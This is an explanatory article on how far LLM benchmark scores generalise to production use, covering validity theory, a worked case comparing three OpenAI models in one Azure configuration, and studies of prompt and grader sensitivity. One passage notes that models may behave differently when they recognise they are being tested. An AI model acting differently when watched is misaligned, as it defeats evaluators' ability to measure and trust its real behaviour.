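# External validity of LLM benchmark results: from fixed prompts and single cloud regions to production traffic

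## What external validity means for a benchmark score

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request. A benchmark for an LLM is a set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and companies consult them when they choose one for a product. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that the benchmarks cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have.

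External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was measured. A benchmark score comes from one set of questions and instructions, with the model run by one company in a particular week. Readers usually care about other conditions, such as how the model will handle their own customers' messages next month. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES's guide for outside evaluators. NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union.

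### How a benchmark run works

GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a convenient example because its setup is simple. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, has described the benchmarking process in detail.

The evaluator's program inserts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt template, which contains reusable instructions for the model. One common template includes instructions to think step by step and give the answer on the last line in a set format. Another calls for only the letter of the correct option. The program may also add a system message, a general instruction placed before the question, and it sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Epoch AI compared four public implementations and found default temperatures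 of 0, 0.5 or 1 and different prompt wording in each. Two organisations can therefore both report a score on "GPQA-Diamond" after sending their models rather different text.

Teams that build products on LLMs usually choose the instructions, input layout and required output format once, then use them for every test item. Together, these make up the prompt contract. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) gives a typical contract for sorting customer-support tickets, which requires the model to act as a strict classifier and return only valid JSON with certain fields filled in.

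The program then sends the prompt to an endpoint. An endpoint is a model as one provider serves it, with a given version, numerical precision, settings and region. A provider can reduce the precision, storing the model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory, which may change the answers. A region is a group of a cloud company's data centres in one area, and the customer chooses it when setting up the service. An inference backend is the software behind the endpoint that runs the trained model; vLLM and llama.cpp are two widely used ones. Several companies may offer the same model under the same name, and NAAIMES warns that what they serve can differ materially in capability. The evaluator controls the prompt but often cannot see what happens behind a provider's endpoint.

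The evaluator then grades the replies. For a multiple-choice question, a few lines of code search the reply for a letter. For a programming task, the evaluator runs the model's code against a set of tests. Free text is harder to grade, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. NAAIMES advises them to check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, since the judge has its own version, prompt and errors.

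Finally, the program averages the grades. Many evaluators give the model each item several times, and each attempt is called a trial. Replies can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches incoming requests. Counting an item as solved if any of ten trials succeeds measures something different from averaging success over all ten.

All of this is offline evaluation, in which the evaluator tests the model on stored inputs, before or apart from live use. Production traffic, by contrast, consists of the requests that real users and programs send to a live system.

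### Internal, construct and external validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell first defined internal and external validity in 1957. Campbell and Stanley took up the distinction in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 chapter on research in teaching. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this specific instance, and they thought an experiment could not be interpreted without it. External validity concerns the "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" to which the effect extends. They thought this question could never be completely answered, and they observed that the two kinds of validity often conflict. The same conflict arises in benchmarking, where an evaluator who holds the prompt, endpoint and hour constant gets a clean comparison between models, but only for those conditions.

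Four decades later, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) refined the scheme in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. External validity, as they defined it, concerns whether a cause-effect relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, including variations the experiment never covered. They also insisted that validity is a property of inferences and that no method guarantees it. External validity therefore belongs to the conclusions drawn from a benchmark score rather than to the benchmark itself, so the same score can be good evidence of how a model handles English support tickets but poor evidence of how it handles German ones.

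Take a company that tests two models, A and B, on sorting support tickets, and finds that A does better.

Suppose that B's provider had an outage during the test, and the evaluator's program counted every unanswered request as a wrong answer. The comparison would lack internal validity, because A's lead may be due entirely to the outage.

Now suppose that both models ran without trouble, but a reply with a missing bracket scored zero even when the model had picked the right department. If the company reports the result as "understanding of customer requests", the score partly measures formatting. This is a failure of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. The paper splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric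 and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the 445 benchmarks that the paper reviewed, 21.1% included items that required structured output such as JSON, and it recommends testing that skill separately.

Lastly, suppose the comparison was fair and the metric was sound. The test tickets were in English, dated from last spring, and went one at a time to a single region late at night. The live service will also get German tickets with error logs pasted into them, and most tickets will arrive on Monday morning. External validity concerns whether A's score and its lead will hold under these new conditions.

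Scientists disagree about how far results can be extended beyond the conditions tested. Shadish and colleagues report that some feel responsible only for the cases they studied. The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that most questions of external validity arise after a study is over and concern cases it left out. Shadish and colleagues side with Cronbach because such extrapolations usually change only some features of a study. They could not construct a plausible example in which every feature changed at once, but LLM products come close. A company that reads a public exam score and then launches a chat assistant may have changed the questions, the prompt, the provider, the users and the measure of success in a single step. Moving a tested assistant to a second region is a much smaller extrapolation, so the old score can be trusted more there.

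### The gap between test and production

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let *i* be an item, and let *c* be everything else about the setting: prompt, model version, endpoint, time and grader. Write Y(*i*, *c*) for the score that the model would get on item *i* in setting *c*, averaged over many trials. A benchmark uses *n* items and one fixed setting, *c*₀. Its score S is the average of the *n* grades *y* that the evaluator observed:

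S = [ y(*i*₁, *c*₀) + y(*i*₂, *c*₀) + … + y(*i*ₙ, *c*₀) ] / *n*

The production quantity P is also an average, taken over the items and settings that occur in use. If w(*i*, *c*) is the share of production traffic that consists of item *i* in setting *c*, then

P = sum over all *i* and *c* of w(*i*, *c*) × Y(*i*, *c*)

One more quantity links the two. Let M be the average score that the model would get in setting *c*₀ on the whole population of questions from which the benchmark's items came. Then

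S − P = (S − M) + (M − P)

The term S − M is sampling error, which arises because the evaluator drew these particular *n* questions and got these particular replies. Its typical size is proportional to 1/√*n*, so using four times as many questions halves it. The term M − P is the effect of the setting and the kind of question. It doesn't depend on *n*, so a longer test of the same sort doesn't change it.

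Suppose 70% of a service's requests resemble the test in every respect, and the model handles 90% of them correctly. The other 30% are longer, come in a second language and go through another endpoint, and the model handles 70% of those correctly. The production rate, P, is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%. An evaluator who tests 50 items of the first kind and sees 45 correct answers can report 90% with a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points, which happens to include 84%. With 5,000 items and 4,500 correct answers, the margin shrinks to less than one point. The larger test estimates M more precisely, but an evaluator who takes its result as an estimate of P will be more confident in a wrong answer.

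Evaluators fairly often neglect even the sampling error. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Part of the trouble is that the error depends on what one is trying to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance across the broader universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question, and more trials per item reduce it. Generalized accuracy, which is M in the notation above, has additional uncertainty from the selection of questions, which repeated trials cannot remove. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both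 measures cover only questions like the benchmark's own.

The term M − P can have several causes, one of which may be the test items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Testing a model on a thousand more such problems would not predict its performance on problems with harder arithmetic. If the evaluator knows the mix of requests in production, reweighting the test items can correct part of the difference. The rest comes from the prompt, the endpoint, the hour and the grader. The evaluator can estimate it only by varying these factors, and needs a formula with a separate term for each source of variation.

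The test situation can also change the behaviour being tested. Campbell and Stanley listed the reactive effects of experimental arrangements among the threats to external validity, because people who know they are in an experiment may act differently. LLMs can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. NAAIMES counts this recognition, called evaluation awareness, as a challenge to external validity because the cues that prompt it are unlikely to occur in real use.

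A benchmark score can overstate or understate how well a service will do in production. A benchmark of unusually hard questions can understate it. Separate differences between the test and production can also cancel out, so that a narrow test comes close to the production rate by luck.

### Three claims people make from one score

The weakest claim is a record that this system scored 90% on this test in this setting. It requires a correct run and honest documentation, including the model version, the provider and the prompt. It doesn't extend to other settings, and it is hard to interpret on its own. Campbell and Stanley held that scientific evidence requires at least one comparison. For the same reason, NAAIMES recommends baselines such as human performance. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 10% on a given test is strong or poor.

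A ranking is a further claim, that system A beats system B. It requires internal validity, because any difference in how the evaluator treated the two systems may show up as a difference between them. But a ranking can hold in a new setting even when the individual scores do not. Suppose A scores 90% and B 85% in the test, and each loses 10 points in production. A still leads, 80% to 75%. If A loses 10 points and B only 2, B leads, 83% to 80%. Shadish and colleagues describe threats to external validity as interactions of this kind, in which the size of an effect depends on the units, treatments, outcomes or settings. Whether a ranking holds therefore depends on whether the new conditions hurt one system more than the other, which a test in a single setting cannot show.

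The strongest claim is a forecast, such as that the live service will succeed 90% of the time. The forecaster needs to know the success rate in each setting that matters and the share of traffic each setting will receive. Both must be estimated for a future period, when the provider may have updated the model and users may have changed their habits. Breaking results down by slice (a subset of inputs with a shared property, such as language or length) helps because an average can hide a slice in which the system mostly fails. Inputs on which models, graders or repeated runs give different results form a disagreement slice, and people checking answers by hand often start there.

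A forecast also needs a definition of success, which rarely means correct answers alone. Success can also depend on speed, usually measured as p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed. For systems that look up documents before they answer, it can include faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Maiorano combines measures like these with cost and rule-following into a single readiness score.

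Companies act on benchmark scores through a release gate, an automatic check that blocks a new version when its test results miss a threshold. The claim the gate depends on varies with how its owners set the threshold. If the new version must do no worse than the current one in the same test, the two versions only need to rank in the same order in production as in the test. If the rule is "at least 90% correct", and the owners take that to mean that nine in ten customers will get a correct answer, they are using the score as a forecast of accuracy in production.

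## A worked case: three models tested in one Azure configuration

The readiness harness, the source of the support-ticket prompt discussed above, is a program that tests an LLM product, combines the results into one score and determines whether a new version can be released. Maiorano released it in March 2026 with results for three OpenAI models: gpt-4.1, its smaller version gpt-4.1-mini, and the newer gpt-5.2. Maiorano ran all three with fixed prompts in one region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The newest model came last by a wide margin on one test, and Maiorano published enough detail for readers to trace why.

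### The tests

Some of the tests concern ticket routing, or sending a support ticket to the right department's queue. Maiorano used two public collections, one with 47,837 IT tickets in eight queues and one with 28,587 English and German customer-support tickets in ten queues. The model also had to decide whether to escalate each ticket, and a policy forbade it from asking customers for passwords.

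The other tests concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. One collection, SciFact, pairs scientific claims with the abstracts of papers that bear on them. The other, FiQA, contains questions and passages about finance. Maiorano tested with *k*, the number of passages the model receives, set to 3, 5 and 10.

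Each retrieval run had 60 queries. Three models, three values of *k*, three random samples and three sets of scoring weights make 81 runs per collection, or 162 in all. Every model got the same 60 queries from a given sample, which makes the comparison between models fair but also means the 9,720 answers come from at most 180 different questions per collection.

Maiorano kept only the latest valid run for each combination and required the grading software to finish without errors. A few runs showed p95 latencies of 32 to 33 seconds, which Maiorano attributes to connection timeouts at Azure. An analyst can reasonably exclude such runs when comparing models, but customers of a live service would have experienced those delays.

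The harness measures faithfulness with a method that Es, James and colleagues introduced in *Ragas* (2023). An LLM judge breaks the answer into statements and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. A true statement that the passages don't support therefore lowers the score as much as a false one.

### A score with missing terms

The readiness score, R, is a weighted average of up to six measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Some tasks lack some of the measurements, since a finance question has no correct queue, for example. Maiorano leaves the missing ones out and divides by the weights that remain:

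R = (sum of weight × measurement, over those present) / (sum of the weights of those present)

Dropping a term in this way gives the same result as filling the gap with the average of the other terms, and it changes how much each remaining term counts. The three sets of weights are cost-first, risk-first and SLA-first. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a promise about matters such as response time, and the SLA-first weights favour speed. For retrieval tasks, only four of the SLA-first weights apply (0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 0.65), so latency makes up 0.30/0.65 of the score, or about 46%.

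| Measurement | SLA-first weight | Share of R, ticket tasks | Share of R, retrieval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow success | 0.20 | 22% | – |
| Policy compliance | 0.15 | 17% | – |
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 17% | 23% |
| Retrieval hit rate | 0.10 | – | 15% |
| Cost | 0.10 | 11% | 15% |
| Latency | 0.30 | 33% | 46% |

An R of 0.80 on tickets therefore measures something different from an R of 0.80 on finance questions, and Maiorano labels each exported score with the terms used to calculate it. The tests were also meant to measure whether the answer addressed the question, but this measurement returned no value in any run, so the score excludes it.

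### Results on finance and science questions

These are the averages over the three samples, with five passages per question and SLA-first weights. The ± figures are standard deviations between samples.

| Model | FiQA faithfulness | FiQA R | FiQA p95 | SciFact R | SciFact p95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.777 ± 0.069 | 0.808 | 4.0 s | 0.811 | 3.5 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.665 ± 0.047 | 0.782 | 3.6 s | 0.798 | 3.2 s |
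| gpt-5.2 | 0.387 ± 0.016 | 0.710 | 9.0 s | 0.798 | 6.2 s |

On FiQA, the faithfulness of gpt-5.2 was half that of gpt-4.1-mini, a gap many times larger than the variation between samples. The two models were closer on SciFact, where faithfulness averaged 0.63 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.58 for gpt-5.2, and the order of the models depended on the sample. On one SciFact sample, with three passages per question, gpt-5.2 had the highest faithfulness and the highest R of the three models.

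It would be natural to suppose that gpt-5.2 lost on FiQA because it was slow, given that latency makes up 46% of the score. The published figures rule this out. Maiorano ran gpt-5.2 on the same SciFact sample under both SLA-first and cost-first weights, which gives two equations with two unknowns, the cost term C and the latency term L:

0.65 × 0.833 = 0.15 × 0.597 + 0.10 × 0.850 + 0.10 × C + 0.30 × L

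0.60 × 0.758 = 0.15 × 0.626 + 0.15 × 0.850 + 0.20 × C + 0.10 × L

The solution is C ≈ 0.67 and L ≈ 1.00. So gpt-5.2 received full marks for latency, even though its p95 in these runs was 8.1 and 6.4 seconds. gpt-4.1, at around 3 seconds, also gets 1.00 by the same calculation. The latency term apparently depends only on whether a model stays under some limit, and all three did. If so, almost half of the score was a constant that raised every model's total equally.

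The remaining differences in R came mostly from faithfulness. On FiQA, gpt-4.1-mini led gpt-5.2 by 0.098 in R, and the difference in faithfulness accounts for 0.15/0.65 × 0.390 = 0.090 of that. A product owner who chose the SLA-first weights to reward speed would have got a ranking based mostly on faithfulness. Owners who care about the difference between four seconds and nine would need to look at the raw latencies.

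Cost also differed little between the models. On one SciFact sample, the recorded cost was $0.0077 for both gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, which is surprising because gpt-4.1-mini is the smaller model. Cost did matter for the choice of *k*, the number of passages retrieved. Raising *k* from 3 to 10 increased the retrieval hit rate, the share of queries for which the search found a relevant passage, from 0.82 to 0.89 on SciFact and from 0.53 to 0.64 on FiQA. It also increased the recorded cost from under $0.008 to about $0.020. Under cost-first weights, this higher cost lowered the R of gpt-4.1-mini on one SciFact sample from 0.783 to 0.564, while faithfulness changed only slightly.

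### Why gpt-5.2 may have scored low

Maiorano offers two hypotheses. One is that gpt-5.2 paraphrases and combines the passages more freely, and that the faithfulness measure penalises this. The other is that the fixed prompt didn't suit how the newer model follows instructions.

Under Ragas' definition of faithfulness, rewording alone should not lower an answer's score. In an example on Ragas' documentation page, *Faithfulness*, an answer about the first Super Bowl gets a perfect score when checked against a passage that uses only the game's original name, the First AFL–NFL World Championship Game. The judge may still make mistakes on looser paraphrases. When Es and colleagues compared the measure with human judgement, the two agreed in 95% of cases on which of two answers was more faithful. But the questions came from 50 Wikipedia pages, and ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without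 seeing the page. Telling such answers apart is probably easier than grading a finance answer that blends several passages. Maiorano doesn't name the model used as judge in the harness, so readers can't check how it handles paraphrase.

A little outside evidence supports the prompt hypothesis. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 whichever search method supplied the passages, and the paper attributes this to a prompt that told the model to use only those passages and to flag insufficient evidence. However, the paper's grading tool counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the passages. Answers written without any passages scored 0.978, so the high scores may be due more to the lenient definition than to the prompt.

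A third possible explanation for gpt-5.2's lower faithfulness on FiQA is that searches failed more often there. With five passages per question, the search found a relevant one for 84% of SciFact queries but only 57% of FiQA queries. If gpt-5.2 answered from its own knowledge whenever the search failed, and those answers scored zero, then its faithfulness of 0.58 on SciFact implies 0.58/0.84 = 0.69 on successful searches. If it did equally well on successful searches in FiQA, its faithfulness there would be 0.57 × 0.69 = 0.39, almost exactly what Maiorano measured. This may be a coincidence. With the same poor search results, gpt-4.1-mini was more faithful on FiQA than on SciFact, so failed searches could explain the gap only if the two models react to them differently.

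The design can't separate these explanations, because every model answered the retrieval questions under one fixed prompt contract and one automatic judge graded the answers. The difference matters to anyone choosing a model. If the judge misreads paraphrases, gpt-5.2's answers may be fine. If the prompt caused the problem, a quick rewrite might fix it. If gpt-5.2 fills gaps with information from its training, some users would welcome that, but a bank that must cite a source for every statement would not.

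### A simple classifier beat gpt-4.1 at routing

For ticket routing, Maiorano compared gpt-4.1 with a much older technique, a simple classifier based on TF-IDF. TF-IDF turns a ticket into a list of word weights, which are high for words that are common in that ticket but rare in the others. The classifier learns from labelled tickets which words go with which queue. On 200 IT tickets, this baseline chose the right queue 88% of the time. Over six runs with 200 tickets each, gpt-4.1 was correct between 36% and 43% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for random guessing. On the customer-support tickets, the baseline scored 50% and gpt-4.1 about 29%.

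The comparison favoured the classifier, which had learned from tickets with known answers, while gpt-4.1 saw no examples. The IT queues include "Access", "Administrative rights" and "Miscellaneous", and a person or model new to the organisation would probably not know where it draws the line between them. A company with a large stock of sorted tickets has good reason to try the cheap classifier first. The experiment didn't test how well gpt-4.1 would route tickets with some examples in its prompt.

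Maiorano also tried a second version of the routing prompt, which replaced the definitions of the queues with guidance on decisions and a stricter output format. It cut p95 latency by about a tenth on both collections. Routing accuracy rose from 0.393 to 0.408 on IT tickets and barely changed on customer-support tickets (0.295 to 0.292). But the full tables show that the share of replies that complied with the policy fell from 0.97 to 0.89 on customer support and from 0.96 to 0.88 on IT.

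### Release gates and a single ticket

To test the release gates, Maiorano made two deliberately worse versions of the prompt. The "bias" version shifted the model's routing behaviour, and the "policy" version removed key safety constraints. The harness ran each on 60 tickets from each collection and compared the results with a baseline. The gate rejected all four candidates.

The numbers clearly support two of these rejections. With the safety constraints removed, policy compliance fell from 58 of 60 tickets to none on customer support, and from 56 of 60 to none on IT. Routing accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so a team that watched only accuracy would have seen the change as an improvement. This is the study's best argument for a separate policy check. Still, a fall to exactly zero on both collections is odd, because in an example in the paper's appendix, removing a policy reminder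 raised the violation rate to only 0.12. Reading a few of the 120 replies would help show whether they were really unsafe or all failed the same formatting check.

The evidence for rejecting the bias version on IT tickets is much weaker. Policy compliance fell from 0.933 to 0.915. These rates match 56 passes out of 60 before the change and 54 out of 59 after it, with one ticket apparently missing, so failures rose from four to five. Correct routings fell from 23 to 22, and workflow successes from 20 to 18. With the original prompt unchanged, compliance on IT tickets had varied between 0.940 and 0.965 across samples of 200, so a drop of about 0.02 is within what chance produces. The gate's decision was correct in that Maiorano had built the candidate to be worse, but the 60 tickets provided hardly any evidence for it.

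All four candidates were bad by design, so a gate that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record. Maiorano submitted no harmless changes, so the test doesn't show how often the gate blocks them. This matters in practice because the second routing prompt lost 0.08 in policy compliance, as much as the bias version lost on customer-support tickets when the gate rejected it.

### How far the conclusions reach

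Maiorano acknowledges that all runs used one cloud provider and one unnamed region. This mainly limits how far the latency results generalize, since another provider might serve gpt-5.2 faster, and the p95 of a 60-query run depends on its three or four slowest replies. The absolute faithfulness scores might also differ elsewhere. The comparison holds within this configuration, where gpt-5.2 took roughly twice as long as the other two models, or longer, on both collections and at every reported setting.

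Because the prompts were fixed, the FiQA results show only that gpt-4.1-mini scored higher with this prompt, not that it is the better model for finance questions. They do support Maiorano's advice to re-evaluate prompts when moving to a newer model, even one from the same company. A team that had swapped gpt-5.2 into this system without changing the prompt would have seen its faithfulness score drop by 0.28 or more.

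The ticket tests used only gpt-4.1, so it is unknown whether gpt-5.2 would also lose to the TF-IDF classifier or break the password policy as readily. The classifier's lead over gpt-4.1 under these prompts is far too large to be due to sampling variation.

The lack of human validation matters most, because it leaves unclear what the faithfulness scores mean. Latency and routing accuracy don't need a human judge, since they come from timing and the dataset's labels. But faithfulness decided the FiQA ranking, and nobody checked whether people would agree with the automatic grades. Maiorano proposes a manual audit of cases where the models disagree, a gate decision was close, or latency was extreme.

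A companion study, Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), suggests what such an audit might find. Two people judged 60 replies from a different system, a marketing assistant, without seeing the automatic gate's verdicts. They agreed with the gate in 67% and 63% of cases. The gate had accepted 40 of the 60, so a person who approved every reply without reading it would also have agreed 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.17 for one evaluator and 0.00 for the other. Slow replies explain much of the disagreement, because they accounted for 16 of the gate's 20 rejections and a reader of the text can't see how long a reply took to arrive. The gate's wrong acceptances are more worrying. An LLM judge that graded the same replies rejected 9 of the 40 that the gate had accepted, for faults that included truncated answers and invented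 product features.

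## How a fixed prompt limits a result

Maiorano gave all three models the same instructions, which may have suited gpt-5.2 less well than the others. Most benchmarks fix the prompt in this way so that other teams can repeat the test exactly and no model wins because it got clearer instructions. But repeating the test won't reveal whether the instructions favour one model, because every repeat uses the same ones. A team usually writes a prompt by trying several versions on the model it already uses and keeping the one that works best. If it then tests a rival with that prompt, it can unintentionally favour its current model.

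### From the prompt to the grade

An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and all the text so far affects the probability of each possible next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, an edit to the prompt that means nothing to a human reader can change which one the LLM picks.

Changing a single word in a prompt can change a model's score. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a word that "excludes" a given letter, then replaced "excludes" with "lacks". Flan-T5-large lost 28 points on average, while Flan-T5-XL, a bigger version of the same model, gained 46. Many prompts also contain worked examples, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists earlier studies in which the choice and order of those examples affected the output. The required output format also matters, because a model that may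 reply only with a letter has no room to reason in its reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" reversed the ranking of four open models, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

In all these cases, the score may have changed because the model answered differently or because the grader could no longer extract a correct answer from the reply. Graders often search the reply for a pattern such as "answer is B". In *ABCD* (2026), such a pattern extracted an answer from more than 95% of most models' replies but only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a pattern for mathematics problems that treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, which would turn a German "1.000",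 meaning one thousand, into 1.

Parsing failures can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly but the grader can parse only 75% of its replies, while model B answers 70% correctly and the grader can parse 98%. If the grader marks unparsed replies wrong, and parsing fails equally often for correct and incorrect answers, A scores 60% and B about 69%.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured these losses for 36 models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and compared pattern-based scores with those of an LLM judge that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. Llama-3 70B lost 30 points on open mathematics problems, 29 of them because the pattern found no final answer. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions because the pattern found an answer but failed to match it to the correct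 option. This loss lowered the model by about 18 places in the ranking.

An evaluator can expose the problem by recording different outcomes separately. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), for example, separates wrong answers, replies that contain no readable answer, and requests that crash or time out. Whether an unreadable reply is a real failure depends on the product. A missing bracket can stop the service if another program must read the reply, but it hardly matters to a customer.

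### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting alone. They wrote rules that generate prompt formats with the same words but different separators, spacing, capitalization and list numbering. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Using larger models or adding worked examples did not eliminate the spread.

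Testing every format on every question is expensive, so the tool FormatSpread concentrates its tests on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst. It keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. It uses half of its budget this way to find the best format. It uses the other half to find the worst, testing the format with the lowest draw instead. With GPT-3.5, the tool covered 320 formats per task for less than $10 on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points.

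Rankings also changed with the format. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, switching to a second format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no single format gave a neutral comparison.

Mizrahi and colleagues did the same for wording, on a much larger scale. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite task instructions, removed the faulty versions by hand, and kept about 200 paraphrases per task. Their study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. For 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, they found two valid instructions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. These pairs were the most extreme among thousands, and each score was based on only 100 questions, so chance probably produced some of them. A result less likely to be due to chance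 is that the choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tackled the cost. Imagine a grid with 100 prompt templates as rows and the benchmark's questions as columns. Their method, PromptEval, tests a small, balanced selection of cells and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that the model answers question *j* correctly under template *i* is

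P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. Fitting these numbers to the tested cells gives an estimate for every other cell, and averaging along a row gives the template's score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates for the price of testing two. The simple form assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can't represent one that helps with law and hurts in algebra. More elaborate versions describe each template by its features, but they still give it one overall quality.

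Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. The spread was small when they averaged over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. But within single subjects, the typical spread was around 10 points. This larger spread matters to product teams because their applications usually resemble one subject more than all 57.

### How much of the spread comes from the grader

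Hua and colleagues suspected that the models were more consistent across prompts than these experiments implied. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and, where they could, scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and does not use a written reply. The other method used an LLM judge, which was given the question, the reply and the correct answer.

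With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options also gives 25%, so conventional scoring with the worst template may have captured none of the model's knowledge. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

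Some of the older results fit the objection that a change of prompt can alter the score without altering the model's ability. In one test by Mizrahi and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to name the longer of two words. It scored 4% without quotation marks around the words and 70% with them. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 4% score suggests that the scoring script rejected the form of the replies, not that the model had become worse at comparing words.

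But the judge didn't remove all the variation. On GPQA-Diamond, the rankings of the same four models had a correlation of only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond. This is a strict measure, since a model with an independent 5% chance of answering wrongly under each template would get all 12 right on just 54% of questions. Still, because people graded the answers, the changes in verdict can't come from rigid answer-matching. These changes largely cancel out in an average, so a model can have a stable score and still give a customer a different answer when the wording changes.

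The judge's prompt also affects results. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions, the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judging prompts that were closer in meaning didn't produce more consistent verdicts, and prompts with similar overall results could still disagree on individual answers. The judge that Hua and colleagues used had an easier task because it was given the correct answer, and replacing it with another model barely changed their results on ARC-Challenge. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional scorer that recognised equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

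### Tests on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, from the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
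|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change closest to what Hua and colleagues studied, had almost no effect on most models' scores. GPT-5 was the exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning and had to reply with a letter. Typos lowered every model's score, and a team can't prevent them by choosing a better template, because users make them. Among the six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

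Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in each model's results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to the prompt. The prompt's part comes from questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. It was about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and ordinary randomness between runs therefore counts as an effect of the prompt. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced the average loss caused by typos and similar changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

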